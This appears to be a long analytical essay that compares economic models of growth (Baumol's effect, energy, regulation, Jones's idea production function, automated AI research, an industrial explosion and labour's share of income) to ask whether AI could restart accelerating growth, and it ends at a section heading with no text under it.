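In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that work in which productivity hardly rises takes up a growing share of an economy. Suppose half of a town's workers make shirts and half cut hair, and people always want one haircut with each shirt. Shirtmakers get 3% more productive every year, but a haircut always takes the same time. To keep the numbers of shirts and haircuts equal, the town moves workers from making shirts to cutting hair.

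| | Start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts per shirtmaker | 1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Share of workers cutting hair | 50% | 81% | 95% |
| Growth of the economy per year | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

The shirtmakers' productivity growth never slows, but the town can never have more than twice the shirts and haircuts it started with. Jones (2025) describes the limit as whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The economist Dietrich Vollrath is cheerful about this, arguing that a country can move its workers into health care and restaurants because it has become so good at making everything else.

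Baumol's effect is real, but it is gradual and doesn't match the timing of the stall well. Services have employed a growing share of American workers for well over a century, and income per person kept growing at about 2% for most of it. During the 1970s, when world growth stopped accelerating, much of the world was still moving people from farms into factories, which should have sped growth up. Some services can also be automated, as telephone exchanges were. The effect is less useful for explaining the stall than for judging what happens if one part of the economy advances much faster than the rest.

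### Energy

Some writers connect the end of accelerating growth with the end of growth in energy use per person. World energy use now averages about 80 gigajoules per person a year, or about 2,500 watts running continuously. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that total use will rise only 8% to a peak in 2035, then fall slightly by 2060. Given United Nations population projections, use per person would stay flat until 2035 and be about a sixth lower by 2060.

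Energy use per person in the United States plateaued in the 1970s, which is about the right time to explain why growth stopped accelerating. But American output per person has more than doubled since then on no more energy per person, so the plateau cannot have been a tight limit. Slower growth and a shift towards services may well have caused the plateau by reducing the demand for energy. The energy explanation is stronger for particular industries. Passenger jets, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, and flying faster would burn more fuel.

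### Is politics the brake?

The accelerationist Nick Land instead thinks that societies restrict capital with rules and spend its gains on other things, so the runaway process still exists but is held back. This can be tested, because governments differ in how much they restrict capital and redirect its gains.

If regulation had stopped the acceleration, the United States should have grown faster before it had much regulation. In 1900 it had no permanent income tax, food and drug regulator or environmental agency. By 1970 it had the first two and was about to get the third. Growth per person was close to 2% a year in both eras. Asterisk similarly argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if all the wars, tariffs and policies of 150 years had cancelled out to leave one steady rate.

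If government intervention had stopped the acceleration, lightly governed economies should also have pulled away from the rest. Hong Kong had perhaps the freest market in the world, yet by Young's estimates its productivity grew only slightly faster than that of Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments steered investment. None of the three kept accelerating as it approached the frontier. Births are also falling under governments as different as those of Iran, Colombia, Thailand and China.

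Timing is the accelerationist's best evidence that politics slowed growth. Rich countries passed many environmental and safety laws around 1970, and productivity growth weakened soon afterwards. But it stayed weak through the deregulation that began later in the 1970s. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organization, reviews research on the question. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone could not explain the decline in the rate at which American firms start, grow and fail. A study by Ufuk Akcigit and two colleagues gives the political explanation more support. It found that market leaders were much more likely than other firms to have political connections, and much less likely to innovate. But this does little to help Land's case, because successful capitalists were themselves slowing growth by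 spending their profits on political protection as well as on machines.

The arithmetic also counts against Land's explanation. A constant burden of taxes and rules would slow growth without ending its acceleration. To turn Roodman's acceleration into steady growth, the burden would have to cut the growth rate by a further third every time output doubled, in every large economy at once. By Land's own argument about competing states, some country should have cut the burden and outgrown the others. An accelerationist can answer that no government has ever really removed the burden, but then no country's record could count against the theory.

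Regulation surely holds back some industries, including housing and nuclear power in many countries. It makes people poorer than they need to be, but it explains little of why growth stopped accelerating.

### What this does to the four accounts

The hyperbolic-growth account wrongly forecast continued acceleration, but it best explains why the acceleration stopped. It depends on higher output leading to a larger population, and birth rates fell in the same decades that growth stopped accelerating. Defenders of the growth-mode account can point to 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the most advanced economies, which is roughly what a growth mode should look like, though Hanson did not expect world growth to fall after the 1960s.

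The stall counts against the capital-feedback account more than against the others. Firms kept reinvesting after 1970, and American investment in research has grown far faster than the economy since the 1930s. A larger share of output was therefore going into the loop that Land describes, yet the growth rate didn't rise.

The end of the acceleration hardly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because until recently people did nearly all the research. Supporters of the idea still have to explain why research would not also become harder for machines.

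### What AI would change

Smaller families broke the link between extra output and extra inventors. AI could restore it, because an economy can buy programs that do research. The number of researchers could then grow much faster, though ideas wouldn't be easier to find. With β at 2.6, research effort that grew 25% a year would support technology growth of nearly 10% a year, against 1.6% now. If firms replaced their researchers with programs once and then stopped adding more, they would get another one-off gain.

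That calculation assumes that AI can do all of the research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) doubts this, because computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which ones to invert. He argues that Baumol's effect will keep growth from accelerating until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that limit production, and he expects AI to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. If software makes up 2% of output and can't easily replace anything else, even an unlimited free supply would make people only about 2% richer. To get past that limit, machines would also have to do other work, such as building houses and looking after the sick.

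Energy and the slow spread of good methods between firms would remain constraints, and AI adds to the demand for energy. The Economic Innovation Group argues that a large number of new ideas from AI may not bring a boom if lagging firms can't or won't adopt them. One reader replied that AI systems, unlike people, can copy everything they have learned to one another in seconds. That would help a firm that already runs such systems, but a hospital would still have to decide to buy one, and a regulator would still have to approve it.

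AI companies can use AI in their own research before hospitals adopt it. How much they gain from this depends on how quickly their research problems get harder. In historical cases, this rate (β) ranges from 0.2 for chips to 2.6 for the whole economy.

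## Models of an intelligence explosion in AI research

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion start from Jones's idea production function and change only where the researchers come from.

### Researchers that run on chips

Jones wrote the speed of progress as:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

As before, L is the number of researchers, λ reflects how much adding more of them helps, and β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. For an AI laboratory, the technology level A is the efficiency of its software, or how much its models achieve with a given amount of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

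Now suppose that AI models can do all of the research as well as people can. The laboratory's research labour then depends on how many copies of its models it can run. Twice as many chips run twice as many copies, and so does software that needs half as much computing per copy. If C is the amount of computing, then:

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's formula gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

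growth of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

If the laboratory gets no more chips, C is constant and whether progress accelerates depends only on the exponent λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the extra research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. As in Kremer's model, better methods support more inventors, but the laboratory can add them without waiting for children to grow up.

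In the table, the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years until efficiency is 1,024 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7% longer | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 7% shorter | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 13% shorter | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16% shorter | 5.2 |

The last three rows all lead to infinity, the third after about 15 years. But over the first thousandfold gain, a laboratory slightly above the threshold doesn't do much better than one slightly below it.

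Replacing human researchers with AI could also speed up progress sharply, whether or not the laboratory is above the threshold. If its chips can run a hundred times as many researchers as it employs, then with λ at 0.5 progress immediately becomes ten times faster. With β at 0.6, progress then slows, but it would not return to its original pace until efficiency had improved ten-billion-fold, and the software would almost certainly reach some other limit first. Even a feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion could therefore produce many years' worth of progress in a short time.

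Researchers often summarize this model with a number called r, but they don't all define it the same way. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent in the growth equation, while Davidson and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, but when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, Ord's r is 1.25 and Davidson and colleagues' is 2.

### Estimating the ratio of λ to β

In Jones's formula, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so researchers can estimate the ratio from the past, when people did the research. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, λ/β is 1.5, and the loop would accelerate if AI took over the research. If λ is 1, the ratio is 5 for computer chips, where β is 0.2, and about 0.4 for the whole American economy, where β is 2.6.

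AI software falls somewhere in between. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates for chess, image recognition and language models. Davidson and colleagues report the other two, which come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Software | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
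| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | – |

Tadepalli's own estimate of λ/β is 1.07. The staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. Most of the disagreement is over how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, λ/β would be about 0.5 at the lowest estimate and about 2.7 at the highest.

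These figures mostly measure how much less computing a laboratory needs for the same result, but better software also lets models do things they couldn't do before. In 2025 Davidson and Houlden raised their estimate to allow for this, then lowered it for limits such as the supply of chips for experiments, arriving at 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows them down, which is reasonable given that the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold.

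### Thinking faster with the same chips

Testing an idea for a better training method takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models used 10%. The model above includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips their experiments need.

Suppose that research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments:

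effort = √(thinking × experiments)

If efficiency doubles, the laboratory can do twice as much thinking, but with the same number of experiments its effort rises by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2. Of the five kinds of software in the table, only problem solvers meet this condition.

The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency halves that amount, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the condition goes back to λ > β. But if a laboratory has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, more efficient software mostly lets it train a better model on the same chips, not run more experiments.

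*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses changes in relative prices to estimate how well research labor can replace computing. Two versions of the model give opposite answers. In the basic version, labor and computing are good substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero. A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers would then get little more done than one with a thousand, because the same supply of chips would limit both. The data on wages and research computing are too limited to choose between the two versions.

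Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that experiments are expensive and that training a model from scratch takes months. They think a laboratory could work around both obstacles, for example by running smaller tests, stopping unpromising ones sooner or choosing more carefully which to run. They still lower their range for λ/β from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to account for experiments.

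Some evidence on scale supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which better algorithms made the main stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. If some methods help mainly at large scale, a laboratory can't find all of them with small-scale tests. But this doesn't show how many of the important methods help mainly at large scale.

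### Many copies of a mediocre researcher

In the formula L = C·A, having more researchers is as good as having better ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord points out that the formula describes an explosion in efficiency or labour supply, not in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But if AI can't yet do some essential part of the research, the formula can just as easily be too optimistic.

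Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. A model's capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, people become the bottleneck, like the barbers in Baumol's town. The table shows the most that research capacity could grow if the laboratory had unlimited computing for its AI researchers. One column uses an elasticity of 0, which means no task can make up for another, and the other uses Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61.

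| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if the elasticity is 0 | Limit if the elasticity is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

If AI capability improves but efficiency doesn't, a laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. That helps for a while, but the problems get harder and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. A lasting explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

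Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his assumptions about how long research tasks take, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

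An explosion requires progress to score above 1 on both measures. On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability scores 3.45 and efficiency 1.07. When he drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both scores were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on old data. The more robust result is that efficiency scored lower than capability in 80% of cases, and that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome.

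I trust the capability figure less than the efficiency figure. Tadepalli estimates the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, most of which are easier to specify and check than deciding which research project is worth a year's work. Ord also notes that a system's time horizon could go to infinity merely because it had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still couldn't learn on the job or think of anything original. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so 49% is too high if chips are the bottleneck.

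### How long one round takes

The formula for dA/dt treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory has to think of an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can contribute to more research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

Suppose a model has an efficiency of 2, and each six-month round adds the square of the current efficiency. Efficiency then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two years, about 3.3 million. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after three months, before the laboratory has finished its first new model.

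When each round takes a fixed time, efficiency never becomes infinite, however large the gains. Growth can still be faster than any exponential because the percentage gain keeps rising.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which is possible only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. In the table, the first round always takes a year.

| Length of later rounds | Time for infinitely many rounds |
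|---|---|
| Always one year | Infinite |
| The nth round takes 1/n of a year | Infinite |
| Each round is 10% shorter than the last | 10 years |
| Each round is half as long as the last | 2 years |
| The nth round takes 1/n² of a year | 1.6 years |

In the second row, the laboratory has finished more than 12,000 rounds after ten years, and each now takes about 43 minutes. The rounds still aren't getting shorter fast enough for a singularity.

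Ord uses an idea from Solomonoff to illustrate a loop whose cycles do shrink fast enough. Suppose chips double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on those chips then do the work for the next doubling. The researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, so each one takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that chips don't have to double in speed each time. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first, but not n times as fast.

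Ord's other condition, that the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity, is much easier to meet, because it holds even if every round adds the same amount. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. Inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but improving that program alone would soon stop helping. Ord therefore expects generation times to stop getting shorter.

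Suppose the first round takes a year, and each round improves efficiency by 10% and takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of a week. Efficiency at first grows 10% a year. After almost ten years and 38 rounds, it is about 37 times higher, and from then on it grows about 140-fold a year. This growth is exponential, with no singularity, until the software approaches some other limit and levels off. Ord thinks a real explosion could well go through these phases. He also points out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it only made research ten times faster, ten years of progress would happen in one.

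In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a delay affects how soon an acceleration becomes visible but need not weaken the feedback itself. Rapid progress alone doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a laboratory can also make fast progress by hiring and buying chips quickly.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether today's loop could sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. In their model, that happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

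- the ratio λ/β;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise 1%;
- the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises 1%.

In the simple model with L = C·A, the last two numbers multiply to 1, which leaves the condition λ > β.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach the threshold. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the introduction of coding agents, which can write and run code on their own. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the threshold.

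So the loop probably isn't strong enough yet, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. Their figure is rough, because engineers may misjudge how much time they save, and writing code faster is not the same as finding better ways to train models. The threshold also depends on how fast research effort has been growing, and there is no public data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI researchers.

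Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can't check them because the company published only the overall shares.

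If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. Under Tadepalli's formula, with an elasticity of 0.61, it would go at most 2.2 times as fast. This calculation leaves out Claude's help on tasks it doesn't lead, so the real speed-up could be larger. Still, a rapid rise in the share of automated work doesn't necessarily mean an equally rapid rise in the pace of research.

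OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to work on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition and Anthropic's percentage describe different things, so they can't show which company is closer to automating its research.

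### A spurt, or an explosion confined to software

Even a loop that becomes strong enough might not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model than with others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing, training still needs half as much as before, so efficiency doubles and then stops rising. They call such a burst a "growth spurt". A program that already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum speed can likewise get only twice as fast. The spurt continues only if AI learns to improve the part that now limits progress.

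An acceleration might also have little effect outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The loop depends only on the narrow ones. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, which makes it easier to train models on such problems. It can't as easily check whether a patient got the right care or a company chose the right product. Software research and mathematics could therefore speed up enormously while most other work changed much more slowly.

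## Whether machine labour would complete the loop of capital

An intelligence explosion confined to software would leave most of the economy as it was, but Nick Land makes the broader claim that machine intelligence completes the loop in which profit buys machinery and machinery produces profit. At present, profit buys more looms but not more weavers, which is why returns to capital diminish in Solow's model. If machines could do the weavers' work, investment could supply both the looms and the labour to run them.

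Such workers might be cheap. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects mass production to bring the price of a humanoid robot down to tens of thousands of dollars, because robots, like cars, consist mostly of metal, motors, batteries and electronics. A $30,000 robot that worked round the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks.

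This assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Binder means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks any such AI could also run a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. He doesn't think today's systems are close to AGI.

### How much of the work machines take over

When machines take over more tasks, capital's share of income rises and diminishing returns set in more slowly. The table starts from Solow's economy, in which capital earned a third of income, and raises that share while keeping the elasticity of substitution at 1.

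| Capital's share of income | Long-run output per worker after the saving rate doubles |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 times higher |
| Half | 2 times higher |
| Two thirds | 4 times higher |
| 90% | 512 times higher |
| 100% | Grows without limit |

Growth still ends in every row but the last, though in the 90% row it would take centuries to do so.

The gains from partial automation are much smaller if people's remaining tasks are hard to replace. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of the work people now do at computers, which is worth about a third of output. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by half.

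If machines do all the work of production, output grows in proportion to capital. This is the AK economy, which grew a steady 28% a year when people reinvested everything. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not cause it without automated production.

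Suppose that machines do the research as well, that their number doubles in the first year, and that each doubling makes every machine 10% more productive. The second doubling then takes about eleven months. Ten doublings take just under seven years instead of ten, and infinitely many would fit into eleven years. A 10% gain is modest. Economists use β to measure how fast ideas get harder to find. With the American economy's β of 2.6, each doubling of research effort eventually improves technology by about 30%, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over four years.

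Machines that build more machines keep adding researchers, so any improvement in the machines makes the next doubling faster. Ideas getting harder to find therefore doesn't prevent acceleration here, although it can when a laboratory has a fixed number of chips. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, also found that growth could explode if AI completely took over both production and research, but they stressed that one essential, hard-to-improve task could prevent this.

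Some economists think that far less automation would be enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy that spends part of its output on computing to run AI workers, which make goods and improve algorithms and chips. In their model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would produce explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods.

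The 13% depends on an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so the tasks left to people can never become a bottleneck. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge this and believe that such bottlenecks matter. They add that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to explode.

### Three loops, and the capital they need

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve itself and gives rough odds that each would accelerate if AI took over all the work, leaving aside regulation and war. The last column gives estimates of how much effective computing could grow before reaching physical limits.

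| Loop | New capital | Main delay | Odds of accelerating alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | None | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Better chip designs | Refitted factories, new chips | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| More chips | New factories, robots and mines | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The software loop is the quickest because it runs on chips the laboratory already has. The chip-production loop is slow but the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robots makes the loop accelerate. Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at 75% for software and chip design together and 90% for all three loops.

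So an intelligence explosion could still happen even if software improvements alone didn't cause one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, advances in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up after AI and robots take over chip production, until effective computing doubles in months or less.

### Factories that build factories

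Binder asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow with the methods American industry used in 2017, assuming no improvement in technology. He calls the result an industrial explosion. His data are input–output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and his method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann.

Suppose an economy has two industries, steel and machine-building, and in a year one machine can make either a ton of steel or, using a ton of steel, another machine. The economy grows fastest when half its machines make steel and half build machines, which raises the number of machines by 50% a year. If steel took twice as many machines per ton, the fastest possible growth would fall to 33%. Von Neumann's method finds the fastest-growing mix for any number of industries.

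In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder calculates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week factories run. This allows for robots, computing, poorer ores and construction delays. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time is 1.2 to 2.2 years. Growth is much faster than the AK economy's 28%, mainly because Binder's economy shifts from consumer goods and services to machinery, metals and construction. Part 3 argues that it could grow faster still, because today's production methods are designed to save labour, which would no longer be scarce.

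Today's economy would need time to get there. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production is starting from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that it would double about every three years on average. The paper also finds that a shortage of precision gearboxes limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, which is still about 30 times current output.

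The person who reposted Binder's interview in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

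### Land, materials and construction time

Land is the only input that machines can't make. If its share of output is a tenth, as it is for natural resources in Roodman's model, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by only 1.87, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The growth rate would halve after ten doublings, by which time the economy would be a thousand times larger. An improvement in technology of about 7% per doubling would offset the loss. Land would limit growth sooner if factories and mines could not economize on it.

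The need for metals would probably slow growth only a little, because mining is about 1% of output. Copper is among the worst cases, though aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses. Mines now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and an economy ten times the size might have to dig ore of 0.15%, which takes over three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about a fortieth over the first few doublings.

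Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that cleaner methods could keep up. They expect the scale of an AI boom to outweigh any savings, because firms usually respond to a more efficient factory by producing more.

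Construction delays also matter more in a fast economy. When output doubles every ten months, spending two years building a factory ties up materials that could have more than doubled elsewhere. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. This looks optimistic for chip factories, which take years to build. A reader of his series thought that chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so it could build more chip factories to make up for the wait. The reader doubted that money alone could expand such a complicated industry so fast. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip might be much easier to scale up than the most advanced ones.

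### The work that still needs people

Jones and Tonetti expect the slowest part of the economy to be the tasks that still need people, which they call weak links, such as rewiring an old house or looking after a confused patient at night. Computers provide some evidence for their view. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would have this effect, because an input that becomes plentiful loses value when the inputs used with it stay scarce.

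As machines take over more tasks, those left to people also slow growth less. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had improved but never taken on a new task.

They then simulate two futures. If automation continues at its past pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady 2% growth. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth nearly reaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The fast simulation starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

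Binder thinks it would matter little if a few tasks still needed people, because workers from the automated tasks could move to them. If one task in twenty still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the same case gives only a 3.6-fold increase, because it keeps people in their current jobs. If everyone moved to the remaining tasks, the same formula with their elasticity would give about a 72-fold increase. How far growth could go therefore depends heavily on whether, and how quickly, people such as accountants can become electricians and nurses.

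In Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations, growth speeds up slowly even though workers change tasks, because machines are assumed to take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, as they did in the past. That figure came from asking ChatGPT which tasks had become automated and when. If the true rate was half as high, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The simulations are useful for showing how growth would change if automation continued at its past pace, but they can't show whether AI will break with the past.

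### Who would earn the income and buy the output

Jones and Tonetti find that automation won't necessarily give nearly all income to the owners of machines. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need people, it eventually falls towards zero, because whatever machines make becomes almost free and people spend their money on the work people still do. In an intermediate case it stays near its present 37%. In their slow simulation these futures look the same for the next 75 years, so a stable share today is no evidence about which will happen.

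Trammell and Korinek expect full automation of production to lower labour's share of output sharply. Wages could still rise, because they also depend on total output. If labour's share fell from two thirds to 1%, output would have to grow about 67-fold to keep total wages the same. Whether output would grow enough to make up for the falling share depends partly on how scarce natural resources are.

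Labour might keep a large share of income if people still wanted human singers and waiters after machines could do the same work. Human labour would then be what economists call a luxury, something on which people spend a growing part of their income as they get richer. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026), which recommends an essay by Trammell on this question, is sceptical because for 200 years people have given up local tailors and musicians for catalogues and recordings. It also notes that labour's share is a poor guide to production. Even if people spent most of their income on one another's services, the output of everything else could still double every year.

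If most income goes to a few owners, other people may be unable to buy what the machines produce. One reader of Binder's series asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" O'Neill and colleagues argue that sustaining demand would require a wealth tax and a basic income.

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, factories buy steel and machines to build more factories, so investment supplies the demand instead of consumption. The reader doubted that people would want this for long if they stayed in control. Binder's answer is competition. If two equal countries could each grow at his fastest rates and one consumed half its output, the other would be producing about twice as much within two years. Governments afraid of their neighbours might well keep building factories that nobody wanted for their own sake. This resembles Land's argument about rival states, and it gives people a reason to reinvest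 without making the machines independent of them.

### The loop that already runs

A version of this loop is running now. AI companies buy chips, use them to build better models, sell access to the models and buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. Together, these gains multiply what the industry could do with its chips about tenfold a year.

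To pay for that growth in chips out of earnings alone, AI would have to return about 120% a year on the money invested in them, after running costs and with nothing left for shareholders. In Binder's figures for an ordinary data centre, an eight-chip server, with its share of the building, power and cooling, costs about $425,000 and rents for about $140,000 a year. Running costs take about 45% of the rent, which leaves a return of roughly 18% before depreciation. A company that sells the use of its own models can earn more than the rent on the chips, but its return would have to be more than six times that 18%. Chips also get cheaper each year, which lowers the required return, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

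So earnings from AI can't plausibly have paid for most of the expansion. The rest has to come from investors, lenders and the profits of older businesses. This fits Land's view that prices based on expected profits would steer capital into intelligent machines. But depending on outside money also means that outsiders can slow the loop. If investors stopped believing in the future profits, the stock of chips could grow only as fast as AI's earnings allowed, and at an 18% return most of those earnings might go on replacing old chips.

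### The old loop or a different one

Binder's factories would stop multiplying as soon as their owners stopped reinvesting, but a laboratory with fully automated researchers could keep improving its software without new investment, using the chips it had, at least until the improvements ran out. If research stopped instead, the laboratory would stop improving, while the factories would keep doubling about every year with their old designs.

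Land is right that if robots and AI did all the work of production, they would complete the loop of capital, because investment could then produce labour, the input that had held the loop back. But the completed loop would still grow only exponentially.

A rising growth rate requires machines to do research too, which is new. Machine research doesn't depend on profit, and in software it doesn't even need new capital. So far, capital accumulation has mainly funded it. The two processes would merge only in the chip-production loop, where factories make the chips that run the AI researchers who design better factories. People still do most of the work in those factories, so even there Land's claim that capital and machine intelligence are one process remains a forecast.

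## Observations that would tell the accounts apart

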